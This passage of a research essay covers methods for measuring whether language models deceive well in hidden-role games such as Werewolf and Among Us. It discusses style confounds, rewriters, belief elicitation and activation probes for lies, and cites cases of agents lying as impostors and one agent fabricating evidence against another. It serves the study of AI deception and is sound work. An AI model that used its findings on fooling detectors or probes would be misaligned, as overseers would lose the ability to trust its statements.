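The evaluator should keep model names out of prompts, player names and message headers, and should search the transcripts for players who mention which model they are.

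### A player who was quiet for technical reasons

Players can also become outsiders for reasons unrelated to their model's style. *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (Tekofsky) describes a game in the AI Village, a project where agents on different models share a group chat and each have their own computer. Twelve agents built a video game together. Each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 became a saboteur, who had to slip egg references into the video game without being caught. The agents could call meetings and vote a suspect out for the day.

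GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but technical problems kept it rather quiet on the first day, and the others grew wary of it. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was so convinced of GPT-5's guilt that it claimed to find the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of GPT-5's scripts. The vote against GPT-5 was unanimous, and GPT-5 apologised.

This is a single case, and the agents came from so many models that GPT-5's was not the only unfamiliar voice. But if GPT-5 had been a saboteur that day, the vote would have looked like a successful detection. Tekofsky also reports that the more capable agents sometimes mistook weaker agents' errors for sabotage. An evaluator should record each model's failed calls, long delays and empty messages, and rerun any game in which these problems kept a player from speaking.

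### Two ways of pairing models

Foaster, a company that builds AI agents, ran a Werewolf tournament in which each pair of seven models played ten matches, with two wolves on one model and four villagers on the other. Foaster then calculated two Elo ratings for each model, one as wolf and one as villager. (Elo is the chess rating system, in which a win against a stronger opponent earns more points.) The two ratings separate a model's skill at lying from its skill at catching liars, which same-model games cannot do.

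But the design cannot separate the effect of lying from the outsider effect, because the wolves always run on a different model from the villagers. Both wolves also always run on the same model as each other, so a villager could find them every time just by sorting the players by style. A random guess at two of the other five players would be right one time in ten.

Some of the villagers' reasoning in the published games may reflect this. In one game, Qwen3 villagers accused two Grok 4 wolves of defending each other in sync. In another, a villager noticed that one GPT-5-mini wolf was repeating the other's case point for point. Foaster treats this as a failure to hide coordination, which may well be right, but two copies of the same model might also produce similar arguments without coordinating. The tournament had no games to check this, in which two honest copies of one model played among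 agents running other models.

GPT-5 had by far the highest rating as a wolf, so a strong player can evidently do well as an outsider. These pairings don't show whether GPT-5 lied well or whether other models trust it in any role.

Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* used a different game, with nine models and 90,720 matches. Three of four players receive the same word, and the impostor receives a related one. All four describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Impostors won between 27.8 and 69.0 percent of the time, depending on the model. Because the speaking order was random, Fu could estimate its effect separately from the role's. Speaking in the middle or late lowered the impostor's chances by 1.11 points, a much smaller effect than in Mini-Mafia and in the opposite direction.

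The number of matches is exactly 30 times the 3,024 ways to seat four different models out of nine, although other schemes could give the same total. If every game did have four different models, no player would be the only one whose model differed from the rest. Even then, the impostor's win rate would not measure only lying, because the impostor has a different word and describing it accurately may be enough to give them away.

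### Building a balanced game

The basic comparison tests the same model among its own copies, then among copies of a second model, then a third. In each group, the model lies in some games and plays honestly in others, including some where another player lies. The games it plays honestly measure the outsider effect for that group and provide the false-accusation rate needed to calculate d′.

When possible, each model should have several players in the same game. Foaster's six-player game could have three players on each model, with the two wolves drawn at random from all six. A player on either model would be a wolf one time in three, so voting against a particular voice would not help. The wolves would share a model in 40 percent of games, and comparing those games with the rest would show whether wolves with similar voices are easier to catch. The evaluator should not guarantee one wolf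 per model, because players who worked this out could clear a model's other players after finding its wolf.

In smaller games, every player can run on a different model. The evaluator then needs to rotate the models through the seats, so that no model benefits from speaking last more often than the others. For four models, A to D, the following four orders are enough:

| Order | Speaks first | Second | Third | Last |
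|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Across the four orders, every model speaks once in each position and once directly after each of the others. Playing each order four times, with a different liar each time, takes 16 games. Each model then lies once from every position and is honest in the other 12 games, which give its false-accusation rate. Playing this block of 16 games four times, and moving the names along by one seat after each block, would also give every model every name equally often. These 64 games are far too few for precise rates, but the evaluator can repeat the set as often as the budget allows. Mirakhor (2026) ran a benchmark based on Among Us with 21 model families and more than 8,700 games, so large rosters are feasible.

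The remaining difficulty is that if the liar does worse among a second model's players, they may simply be better at detecting lies. Mini-Mafia shows how large this effect can be. With Mistral as the liar and Grok as the detective, the mafia won 46 of 100 games when the voter was Mistral and 2 of 100 when it was Grok. An evaluator who replaced the Mistral voter with Grok would be wrong to attribute the drop in mafia wins to more varied voices.

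To avoid this, the evaluator can first have every candidate model read the same finished transcripts, written by models that will not take part, and name the liar in each. Models with a similar d′ on these transcripts can then share a game. If none are close enough, the evaluator can have one outside reader judge every game, so that the detector stays the same when the players change. That reader should not run on any of the players' models, because it may treat its own copies differently from the other players.

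## Changing the style while keeping the content

Replacing one model with another changes both how a player sounds and how well it reasons. To change only the style, an evaluator can keep the models and roles the same and alter the wording. The evaluator can either give copies of a model different voices or pass every player's messages through a single rewriter, a language model that rephrases them while trying to preserve their claims.

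Giving players different voices is most useful in same-model games. In the simple model of suspicion, this should make the liar slightly harder to find (a detection rate of 60 percent instead of 64 in the earlier example). If the detection rate clearly rises instead, the shared voice made the liar harder to find in some way the formula leaves out, perhaps because the detector kept confusing speakers. A common rewriter is most useful in mixed-model games, where it should shrink the outsider effect without replacing any players.

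### Giving copies different voices

A voice instruction should describe a player's style, not its tactics. One player might be told to write short sentences with contractions, and another to write long sentences without them and address people by name. Neither instruction should mention how certain to sound, how much to reveal or when to accuse someone.

The program should assign voices before roles, then rotate the lying role so that the liar uses each voice equally often. Each voice's honest games then serve as controls for the games in which the liar used it.

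Example lines can help a model keep to a voice. *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (2026) describes Werewolf players whose prompts include personas and example lines. One player spoke of the safety of "our kingdom". The examples should come from conversations unrelated to the game, or players may copy the arguments as well as the style.

Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, changes its style much less. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five temperatures Llama 3.1 8B had used to write a text. It was right 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

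Ordinary persona descriptions may not change the style much either. *Back in Style* compares two ways of writing personas for eight simulated customers, who talk to five customer-service agents. The ordinary descriptions list character traits, motives and example phrases. The alternative, a "sociolinguistic" schema, defines a persona by observable language habits. It sets levels from none to high for features such as questions, message length, filler words and capitals, and adds rules against slipping into an assistant's manner.

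The table shows how often two conversations by the same persona were more alike than two by different personas. A score of 0.5 is nominally chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model playing the customers | Ordinary description | Sociolinguistic schema |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o Realtime (speech) | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
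| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low reasoning | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The schema clearly helped the GPT and Claude models but barely helped Google's. So an evaluator needs to test the voices on the model that will play the game.

The scores below 0.5 probably come from the design of the test. All eight personas went through the same five scenarios, apparently once each per agent, so two conversations by one persona never shared a scenario, while a fifth of the pairs from different personas did. If every persona wrote identically, the pairs with a shared scenario would nearly always look more alike than the pairs without one, and the score would be about 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. Ordinary descriptions may therefore have worked slightly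 better than the table suggests. In a hidden-role game, comparing only messages from different games avoids this problem.

Two personas, the busy multitasker and the tech-savvy expert, stayed at chance or below with every model, even under the schema. Their styles consist mostly of leaving things out, such as filler and politeness. With Claude Opus 5, the anxious customer's conversations were more similar to one another than to other personas' by 0.21, but for the multitasker and the expert the difference was slightly negative. Each voice in a game should therefore have some habit that is visible in its text.

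With GPT-5 mini, removing the rules against sounding like an assistant also lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.52, not far above the 0.45 for ordinary descriptions. Distinct voices did not always sound natural. Some models expressed politeness by repeating "Thank you so much!", and a catchphrase like that could attract suspicion in a game.

The schema would also need editing before use in Mafia. It sets a level of hedging for each persona, and its anxious customer shares full details only after reassurance. A villager with that profile would withhold information, which would change the content of the game as well as its style.

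Before using the voices, the evaluator should check that a speaker classifier can tell them apart in games it was not trained on. Checking liars and honest players separately is worthwhile, because a liar who drops the assigned voice under pressure would have a tell that the experiment created.

### Passing every message through one rewriter

The rewriter has to process honest players' messages as well as the liar's, or the rewriting itself can reveal which messages are lies. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite invented autobiographical stories to seem truthful and left the true stories alone. A trained classifier's accuracy fell from 78 to 71 percent. But the invented stories also shrank from an average of 275 words to 206, while the true ones averaged 311. If the lengths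 follow bell curves, a reader who called the shorter stories lies would have been right about three quarters of the time.

Even when every message goes through the rewriter, traces of the original model can remain. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the output of five chat models. A classifier trained on the paraphrases identified the source model 91.4 percent of the time, compared with 97.8 percent for the originals. Translation into Chinese had about the same effect as paraphrasing. Summarising lowered accuracy to 58.1 percent, still well above the 20 percent expected by chance, but summaries also discard content.

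The evaluator should retrain the speaker classifier on the rewritten messages, since an old classifier may fail simply because the wording is unfamiliar. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, tested rewritten summaries on classifiers trained only on unaltered ones. With every rewriting method they tried, the classifiers misidentified the source model at least 61 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues' result suggests that a retrained classifier might still identify many of the sources, so these errors alone don't show that the disguise worked.

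A rewriter also adds a voice of its own. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that classifiers were more likely to predict an older author after a language model had rewritten a text. A fair comparison should therefore use rewritten text on both sides. *RATE* (2024) does this to measure what reward models, which score other models' answers, respond to. It rewrites a text to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change that attribute back. Comparing the two rewrites largely cancels the rewriter's own influence. In a game, the evaluator could likewise compare messages rewritten in one common voice with messages rephrased in each player's own voice.

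The same detector should then read the original and rewritten transcripts, including those of the truthful controls. The table continues the two-player example in which the player under test has an outsider effect of 1 and a role shift of 0.5.

| Transcript | Honest outsider picked | Lying outsider picked | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 86% | 0.35 |
| Rewriter removes the outsider effect | 50% | 64% | 0.35 |
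| Rewriter also removes half the role shift | 50% | 57% | 0.18 |

Both rewriters lower the detection rate by more than 20 points, but only the second lowers d′. A fall in d′ is still ambiguous, because the liar's tell may have been stylistic, or the rewriter may have removed part of what the liar said. In the first case, we learn something useful about how the detector works.

### Checking that the claims survived

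To find out which, the evaluator can list the claims in each original message and check whether the rewrite keeps them. The list should cover each player's stated location and role, what the player saw, whom the player accuses and why, and how certain the player sounds.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) implements much of this check in a seven-player Werewolf game in which every player runs on DeepSeek. Each player first produces a structured record of its intended action, such as recommending that player 2 vote against player 1. The model then turns the record into a sentence, and a rewriter can change that sentence before the other players see it.

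A program checks that the rewrite keeps the player numbers, roles and actions. A second model checks that the recommendation and its reasons are still there. If a rewrite fails twice, the players receive the original sentence. In a pilot, Li and colleagues also had a model reconstruct the structured record from the rewritten sentence alone. With that step included, the checks caught 99.6 percent of deliberately spoiled rewrites and wrongly rejected about 2 percent of good ones.

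Small changes in meaning can still get through. One original message accused P1 of "deflecting attention onto P4". The simpler version changed this to "push the blame onto P4", and the supposedly neutral version changed it to "turning attention toward P4". All three describe the same event, but the first rewrite is harsher than the original and the second is milder. A polite version of another message added "let's stick together on this one", which could sound like an offer of an alliance.

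People don't always agree on whether a rewrite has kept the original meaning. Two of the researchers judged 52 politeness rewrites and agreed on this question only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement). Both thought the most indirect style had kept the meaning in just 1 of 13 cases. In one rewrite, an accusation that a player looked like a wolf became an invitation for everyone to draw their own conclusions. Li and colleagues left that style out of the main experiment.

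### When vagueness is part of the lie

Hedging is the hardest case because it is part of both style and content. Some people say "I think" out of habit, while a liar may say it to avoid making a claim that someone could disprove. Most of the deception in Milkowski and Weninger's Among Us games was equivocation of this kind.

Cui and colleagues found that ordinary wolves scored higher than ordinary villagers on hedging, uncertainty and certainty. They also gave six models the same public transcript and had each write the next speech, once as a villager and once as a wolf told to talk like a villager. The wolves' speeches contained more expressions of certainty. Nobody checked whether any statement was true, so these differences between roles are not proven signs of lying. But a rewriter that made every player sound equally certain would erase them.

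Suppose that Dev, the liar in a game like Among Us, has killed Ana beside the generator. Chloe says that she spent the whole round in storage and never saw Dev. Dev answers:

"I was mostly around storage, I think. I might have gone past the generator at some point, but I didn't really see anyone."

A light rewrite changes the phrasing and keeps the qualifications:

"I think I was around storage for most of it. I might've passed the generator at some point, but I didn't really see anybody."

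A heavy rewrite removes them:

"I was in storage. I passed the generator and saw nobody."

| Claim | Original | Light rewrite | Heavy rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev was in storage | Mostly, unsure | Mostly, unsure | Stated as fact |
| Dev passed the generator | Possibly, no clear time | Possibly, no clear time | Stated as fact |
| Dev saw nobody | Weak denial | Weak denial | Flat denial |

The heavy rewrite would pass a check that only compares rooms and people, but it could push the detection rate in either direction. It removes the main clue for a detector that flags vague answers. Another detector might find Dev more easily, because the alibi now conflicts more directly with Chloe's account and puts Dev near the body. If Dev were honest but remembered the round poorly, the rewrite could also turn a careful answer into a false one.

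Rewriters often change how certain a statement sounds, even when nobody asks them to. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5 to 64 percent of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty. Asking the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the same certainty lowered the average from 50.6 to 40.1 percent. With those instructions, the changes no longer leaned towards greater certainty, but the remaining errors would still alter many individual alibis.

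Their test for these changes would work in a game too. A model reads the original and the paraphrase without labels, in both orders, and judges which sounds more certain. Its judgments agreed with the average human judgment better than a typical individual's did.

Paraphrasing can itself make deception harder to detect, which is another reason for caution. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrasing on true and invented stories that a classifier had judged correctly with at least 80 percent confidence. After Llama 3.3 paraphrased the stories without any instruction about deception, the classifier labeled 35.4 percent of the invented stories as true, but only 0.8 percent of the true ones as invented.

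Picking only confident, correct judgments makes some reversals likely, but the true stories were selected the same way and hardly any reversed. The paraphrasing itself must therefore have made the invented stories seem more truthful. People wrote the originals, so part of the effect may come from replacing human wording with a model's. The effect could be smaller in a game whose players are all models.

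For hidden-role games, the safest main test is a light rewrite that keeps words such as "maybe" and "probably". The voices will still differ somewhat if some players hedge more than others. The evaluator can also run a heavy rewrite that removes the hedges and compare the results. If d′ is about the same in both, the detector probably relied little on hedging.

### Rewriting after the game or during it

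Rewriting a finished game takes little work and produces a pair of transcripts in which every player takes exactly the same actions. But only an outside reader can judge the transcripts, because the players have already voted. Replies can also stop making sense. If Chloe asks "What do you mean, mostly?" and the rewriter has deleted "mostly" from the line she is answering, she seems to be inventing a quotation.

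When the rewriter works during the game, the other players respond to the altered message and can base their votes on it. This is closer to what the evaluator wants to know, but the conversation soon diverges from the original game. A villager who receives the heavy version of Dev's alibi may challenge it at once, and Dev may then make a claim he never made in the original. Players may also pick up the rewriter's style from the transcript.

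Li and colleagues saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the day with one speaker's wording changed. They also replayed days with nothing changed, and 14 to 16 percent of the other players' votes still came out differently. Without the unchanged replays, they might have attributed this random variation to the changed wording.

Simpler or more elaborate language changed more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, by about 4 percentage points, but neither difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Politeness had no clear effect on votes, and neither manipulation changed players' trust ratings more than the unaltered replays did.

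These results suggest that wording alone has little influence on DeepSeek's votes, but they don't show whether wording helps a liar. Li and colleagues counted how many votes changed, and a changed vote can move towards or away from the liar. They also altered one speaker at a time, leaving the other voices unchanged. No published experiment appears to have passed every player's messages through one rewriter and measured how often the liar was caught. The replays for Li and colleagues' two experiments cost about $195 in model fees, so a first attempt at this need not be expensive.

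## Measuring beliefs as well as wins

Liars can win hidden-role games for reasons that have little to do with what anyone believes. In Among Us, honest players move around a spaceship doing tasks while liars try to kill them unseen. When somebody finds a body or calls a meeting, the group talks and votes on whom to remove. The liars win if they kill enough honest players or, in most versions for language models, if time runs out. A liar who hides well or kills quickly may never need to tell a convincing lie. A split vote can also save a liar. If Dev is the liar and two players vote for him while two vote for Finn, the tie usually removes nobody, so Dev stays even though half the voters identified him.

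In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built MineAmongUs, a version of Among Us inside the video game Minecraft, with six honest players and two liars. In 96 of their games, GPT-4.1 mini played every role, and the honest players had one of two set-ups for memory and planning. The liars won 60 percent of the games against one set-up and 25 percent against the other. The honest players won the other 55 games, all by finishing their tasks and none by voting out both liars, so the difference in win rates does not show that the first set-up was easier to deceive.

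Mini-Mafia avoids most of this because a single vote decides the game. But its skill estimates are based on votes, and a villager can believe the detective and still vote the wrong way. Outcomes can also be about the same whether or not anyone lied, as they were in *Four Bridges*.

### Asking players what they believe

Belief elicitation means privately asking each player how likely it is that each of the others is the liar. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, built this into a version of Among Us called AmongUs-X. Players answer twice per meeting, once before anyone speaks and once just before the vote. The first answer already reflects what the player saw, so any change in the second comes from the discussion.

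Players state their probabilities as numbers, which don't have to add up to 1 because there may be two liars. For models with public weights, the program also asks "Is this player the impostor?" and calculates a belief from the model's probabilities for its next word:

belief = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Mirakhor uses the beliefs to calculate two main scores:

detection error = average of (*b* − *y*)²

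belief change = average of (*b* before discussion − *b* after discussion)

Here *b* is the stated probability that someone is a liar, and *y* is 1 if they are and 0 if not. Detection error averages over everyone one player is judging. Belief change averages over the honest players judging one liar, and is positive if they suspect the liar less after the discussion.

Suppose that Dev, the only liar, has killed Ana and Ewa. Ben, Chloe and Finn are left, and Dev spends the meeting accusing Finn.

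| Player stating the belief | Suspicion of Dev (liar) | Suspicion of Finn (honest) | Suspicion of Ben (honest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.20 → 0.45 | |
| Chloe | 0.40 → 0.35 | 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Finn | 0.20 → 0.35 | | 0.20 → 0.30 |

Average suspicion of Dev rises from 0.30 to 0.40, so Dev's belief change is −0.10. Chloe's detection error before the discussion is (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.2²)/3, or 0.16. Afterwards it is (0.65² + 0.5² + 0.2²)/3, or 0.24. The discussion has left her with a higher error than the 0.22 she would have scored by giving each of the others a probability of one third.

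The evaluator should ask these questions in a separate copy of each player's conversation and then discard the copy, because a belief that stays in the prompt may affect later play. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, a program estimated every player's likely role in Werewolf. When the players could see its estimates, the honest side won 39 percent of 200 games, versus 20.5 percent in matched games without them. The players' actions agreed with the estimates only about 21 percent of the time. The estimates were the program's beliefs rather than the players' own, but the result is still a good reason to record votes and beliefs separately.

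### Results from AmongUs-X

Mirakhor ran 1,920 games in which every player used the same model, covering 21 models in total. In another 6,798 games, with 20 of those models, one model played all the honest players and a different model played all the liars.

In the same-model games, every model's liars were more suspected on average after discussion than before. The belief changes ranged from −0.167 for Gemma 4 31B to −0.005 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Liars still won about 26 percent of the games. Mirakhor concludes that they won by killing and surviving, without deceiving anyone in the sense the score measures.

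The number of liars mattered far more than the model. The table also compares detection skill (1 minus the detection error) with the score a player could get by giving everyone the same probability. The thesis doesn't make that comparison, but it follows from the published share of liars among the players being judged.

| Same-model games | Liars' win rate | Detection skill | Skill from giving everyone the same probability |
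|---|---|---|---|
| 4 honest, 1 liar | 6.5% | 0.871 | 0.82 |
| 5 honest, 1 liar | 7.7% | 0.883 | 0.84 |
| 4 honest, 2 liars | 54.4% | 0.749 | 0.77 |
| 5 honest, 2 liars | 34.8% | 0.776 | 0.78 |

The honest players did somewhat better than uniform guessing when there was one liar, but no better when there were two. These figures suggest that Mirakhor is wrong to describe detection as solved.

The familiar weakness of same-model games also affects belief change, which depends on the listeners as well as the liar. Across the 21 models, belief change had a correlation of −0.75 with detection skill, so liars tended to lose more trust when their model was better at spotting liars. Gemma 4 31B may have the worst belief-change score because its copies are hard to fool.

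The same problem complicates the link between belief change and winning. Mirakhor describes the relationship as flat in same-model games, but a table in the thesis gives a correlation of +0.65. Most of that seems to come from detection skill, because liars facing weak detectors win more and keep more trust. Holding detection skill constant reduces the correlation to about +0.16. This may overcorrect, since good lying also lowers measured detection skill, and the two skills are hard to separate when one model plays both sides.

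### Ratings in the mixed games

For the mixed games, Mirakhor rated each model separately as a liar and as an honest player, based on how often it won in each role. Honest players' ratings had a correlation of +0.81 with detection skill. Liars' ratings had a correlation of only +0.22 with belief change. Their correlation with a score that combines kills and survival was higher (+0.47), which is unsurprising because liars win by killing.

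The contrast is probably real but less sharp than it appears from the two headline numbers. With only 20 models, a correlation of +0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to +0.60. Two other rating systems, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill, gave similar correlations for liars (+0.19 and +0.17) but lower ones for honest players (+0.44 and +0.48). The models also played only 74 of the 380 possible pairings, so some had easier opponents than others.

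A single rating for each model would have been even less informative, because in 26 of the 37 pairs of models that played each other with the roles swapped, the honest side did better whichever model played it.

### Detection within and across model families

The most direct evidence on shared voices comes from comparing mixed games within a model family, such as Claude Sonnet against Claude Haiku, with games across families. If a shared voice makes liars harder to detect, honest players should make larger errors within a family. Their detection error was practically the same, at 0.190 within families and 0.192 across them.

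This evidence is weaker than it looks because liars and honest players never shared a model in either set of games. Their models came from one family and may sound alike, but they aren't identical. Detection was also already too weak for a shared voice to reduce it much, since giving everyone the same probability would have produced an error of about 0.20.

The figures are also hard to check. Another table in the thesis gives errors of 0.012 to 0.033 for what should be the same mixed games, and these can't average to 0.19. Liars make up 2 to 6 percent of the players judged in that table, compared with 20 to 37 percent in the same-model games, so the table probably includes many predictions that don't belong there.

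This also casts doubt on Mirakhor's finding that the stated beliefs were well calibrated, meaning that players judged 70 percent likely to be liars were liars about 70 percent of the time. In the mixed games, stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about 1 percentage point on average. But if only 2 percent of the players judged are liars, answering "0 percent" every time would produce a gap of just 2 points. In the same-model games, the average gap was 10.6 points for stated beliefs and 27.3 for those calculated from word probabilities. Mirakhor attributes these gaps to small samples, but with thousands of predictions per model, chance alone would produce a gap of only about 2 points.

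Liars did worse on average against other models than against their own copies. Mirakhor suggests that some of their apparent skill in same-model games was a "homogeneous-opponent artifact", which would support the worry about identical voices. Another explanation is that some models had been facing weak detectors. The drop was largest for models whose liars had done best against copies, and the model with the best belief change, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was also the second-weakest detector of the 21. Its liars would probably have done worse against better detectors regardless of how anyone sounded. An outsider effect could also have contributed.

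### How much the program helped

AmongUs-X gave its players a lot of help, which makes the results harder to apply to free conversation. After each kill, the program assigned the liar a room to claim as an alibi and offered three lies to choose from: a safe alibi, a story that framed somebody else, and a false sighting of the victim. If the liar's message was incriminating, the program rejected it and required another. With this check, 54.6 percent of liars' messages contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8 percent without it.

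The program also helped the honest players by checking players' claims about where they had been against its own records. It could then add "LIE DETECTED" or "CONFIRMED" to a listener's prompt. Since the program also told liars to claim a room they hadn't been in, it may have exposed some of the lies it had supplied. This could help explain why suspicion of the liars rose for all 21 models. An equally skilled liar might do better in a game where listeners have to notice contradictions themselves.

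When several players had the same part in the discussion, such as reporting evidence or defending themselves, the program also assigned them different speaking styles (direct, methodical, emotional, analytical or conversational). It discouraged them from repeating one another. These are sensible ways to get a livelier debate, but they mean that even the same-model games don't show what happens when every player sounds the same.

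### Belief change about honest players

The most useful addition to AmongUs-X would be a measure of how beliefs about honest players change. Without it, a negative score for liars could just mean that discussion makes everyone more suspicious of everyone. The stated probabilities can all rise because they don't have to add up to 1.

In the example with Dev, average suspicion of Finn rises from 0.25 to 0.475, a belief change of −0.225. An evaluator could compare the two players like this:

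relative belief change = liar's belief change − honest player's belief change

For Dev, this is −0.10 − (−0.225), or +0.125. Dev has lost some trust but has made Finn the main suspect. If Ben and Finn vote for Dev while Chloe and Dev vote for Finn, the vote is tied and Dev survives. Dev seems to have deceived at least one player.

Mirakhor's program already collects the beliefs needed for this, because honest players also judge one another. The closest comparison is the same model playing an honest role in the same seat, as with other truthful controls.

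Measuring beliefs provides more information per game than counting votes, because every listener gives a graded answer at every meeting. Ties and reluctance to vote also don't affect the score. But a relative belief change of zero is as ambiguous as equal rates of detection and false accusation, so the evaluator still needs to test the liar among other models.

### Looking inside the model

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, built an earlier version of the game with five honest players and two liars. They ran 2,054 games with 18 models and gave each model a "Deception Elo" for its games as a liar and a "Detection Elo" for its games as an honest player. After each game, a liar's rating changes by

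32 × (*S* − *E*), where *E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*c − *R*i)/400))

*S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *R*i is the liar's rating and *R*c is the honest players' average rating. If the two ratings are equal, *E* is one half and a win earns 16 points. The liar gets the same 16 points whether it won by talking its way out of suspicion or just by stalling until time ran out, so "Deception Elo" measures how well a model wins as a liar.

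Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 were rated much higher than other models as liars, but not much higher as honest players. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that progress in AI favours deception over detection. Team size may explain some of the difference. A strong model is one of two liars but one of five honest players, so it has less influence on the result when it is honest. That would make the honest ratings more alike.

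In a second experiment, which didn't depend on wins, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on Phi-4 to recognise dishonesty. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. One set of training examples came from instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on Among Us games, using another model's labels for which actions were deceptive. They measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one. Chance is 50 percent, and they report more than 95 percent even when the probe scored only the deceptive statement, without the reasoning before it.

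If a probe can find the liar in a same-model game but readers of the transcript can't, the model's internal state differs between the roles in a way its messages don't reveal. That would make it less likely that the liar had lost track of its role, as Finley did in Kao and colleagues' games. But it wouldn't show that the liar was hiding anything skilfully, because the model could represent its role clearly and still write what any of its copies would have written.

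The probe might also be detecting the role instead of the lie. A liar's prompt in this game begins by identifying the player as an impostor, and it lists the other impostors. Activations at each word depend on the text before it, so traces of those instructions can remain when the model speaks. The judgments of deception also closely matched the impostor role, so the two are hard to tell apart. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their probes might work for uninteresting reasons of this kind, and noticed that the probes also reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion".

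von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show that this is a serious concern. They tested eight existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Many of the probes failed, particularly when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave the answer away. All eight also failed at least one of three further tests, which checked whether they were really responding to something else, such as whether the model had followed its instructions. A new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on more varied data passed all three, so the problem may be fixable. *AgentDecept* (2026) also cautions, drawing on earlier work, that a probe's score is not direct access to a model's beliefs.

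An evaluator could adapt the test with shared prompts to hidden-role games. One comparison would place two statements about where Dev was, one true and one false, after the same liar's prompt. A probe that detects lies should score the false one higher. A second comparison would place a harmless true statement, such as "Ana is dead", after a liar's prompt and after an honest player's. If the scores differ a lot, the probe is mostly detecting the role.

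### Actions and words

In MineAmongUs, liars' actions were a better guide to whether they won than their statements were. Ahn and colleagues identified 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour and had a language model label them in 192 same-model games, half with GPT-4.1 mini and half with Qwen3.6-27B. They then correlated the number of times each behaviour occurred in a game with whether the liars won.

| Behaviour | Type | Correlation with the liars winning |
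|---|---|---|
| Killing when there are no witnesses | Action | +0.43 |
| Fleeing after a kill | Action | +0.41 |
| Not reporting a body | Action | +0.27 |
| Turning a player's own words against them | Words | +0.21 |
| Accusing somebody else in response | Words | +0.16 |
| Inventing an alibi | Words | −0.02 |

The top two behaviours can only happen if a liar kills someone, and killing is how liars usually win. The correlations for these behaviours may therefore reflect the number of kills more than any deception. Ahn and colleagues accept that some of the behaviours they count may just be competent play.

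The results were less consistent when Ahn and colleagues compared models. Among 12 models, the three best liars pretended to do tasks 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three worst. In the 192 same-model games, however, pretending to do tasks was not positively related to winning (−0.07). One of the best three, Kimi-K2.5, also relied heavily on false statements, so talking can evidently be part of a winning strategy.

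Honest players won only 7 of the 192 same-model games by voting out both liars, so words had little chance to affect the result. To find out whether the liars' words deceived anyone, Ahn and colleagues would need to compare those words with changes in the other players' suspicions instead of with wins.

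## Running the full test and reading the result

An evaluator can test whether a model lies well or only sounds like the other players by combining the truthful controls with a change in which models those players run on. The experiment follows one player on the model under test and varies whether that player lies and whether the others run on the same model or a mix of models. None of the experiments described so far ran all four resulting conditions.

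### The four conditions

| Player under test | Among its own copies | Among varied voices |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| Is honest | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |

In a five-player game with varied voices, the other four players each run on a different model, so that the player under test is not the only odd one out. After every game, the same outside reader names one player as the liar, or nobody. The evaluator counts how often the reader accuses the player under test and calculates

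effect of lying = accusation rate when lying − accusation rate when honest

main result = effect of lying among varied voices − effect of lying among copies

In the honest conditions, another player should lie in half of the games and nobody should lie in the other half. If all four conditions have the same number of games, a liar is then present in 75 percent of all games. The honest players' instructions should include that figure in every game.

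The Carrot-Parsnip games in which Claude Haiku 3 played both roles among four Groks do not quite fill the right-hand column, because the Groks all shared one voice and only Haiku's was different. The designer also never put Haiku in the same two roles among other Haikus, so the results can't show whether its lies would have been harder to find there.

### An invented example

Suppose that an evaluator runs 660 games per condition and gets these results. All of the numbers are invented.

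| Invented data | Among copies | Among varied voices |
|---|---|---|
| Accused when lying | 178 of 660 (27%) | 297 of 660 (45%) |
| Accused when honest | 165 of 660 (25%) | 218 of 660 (33%) |
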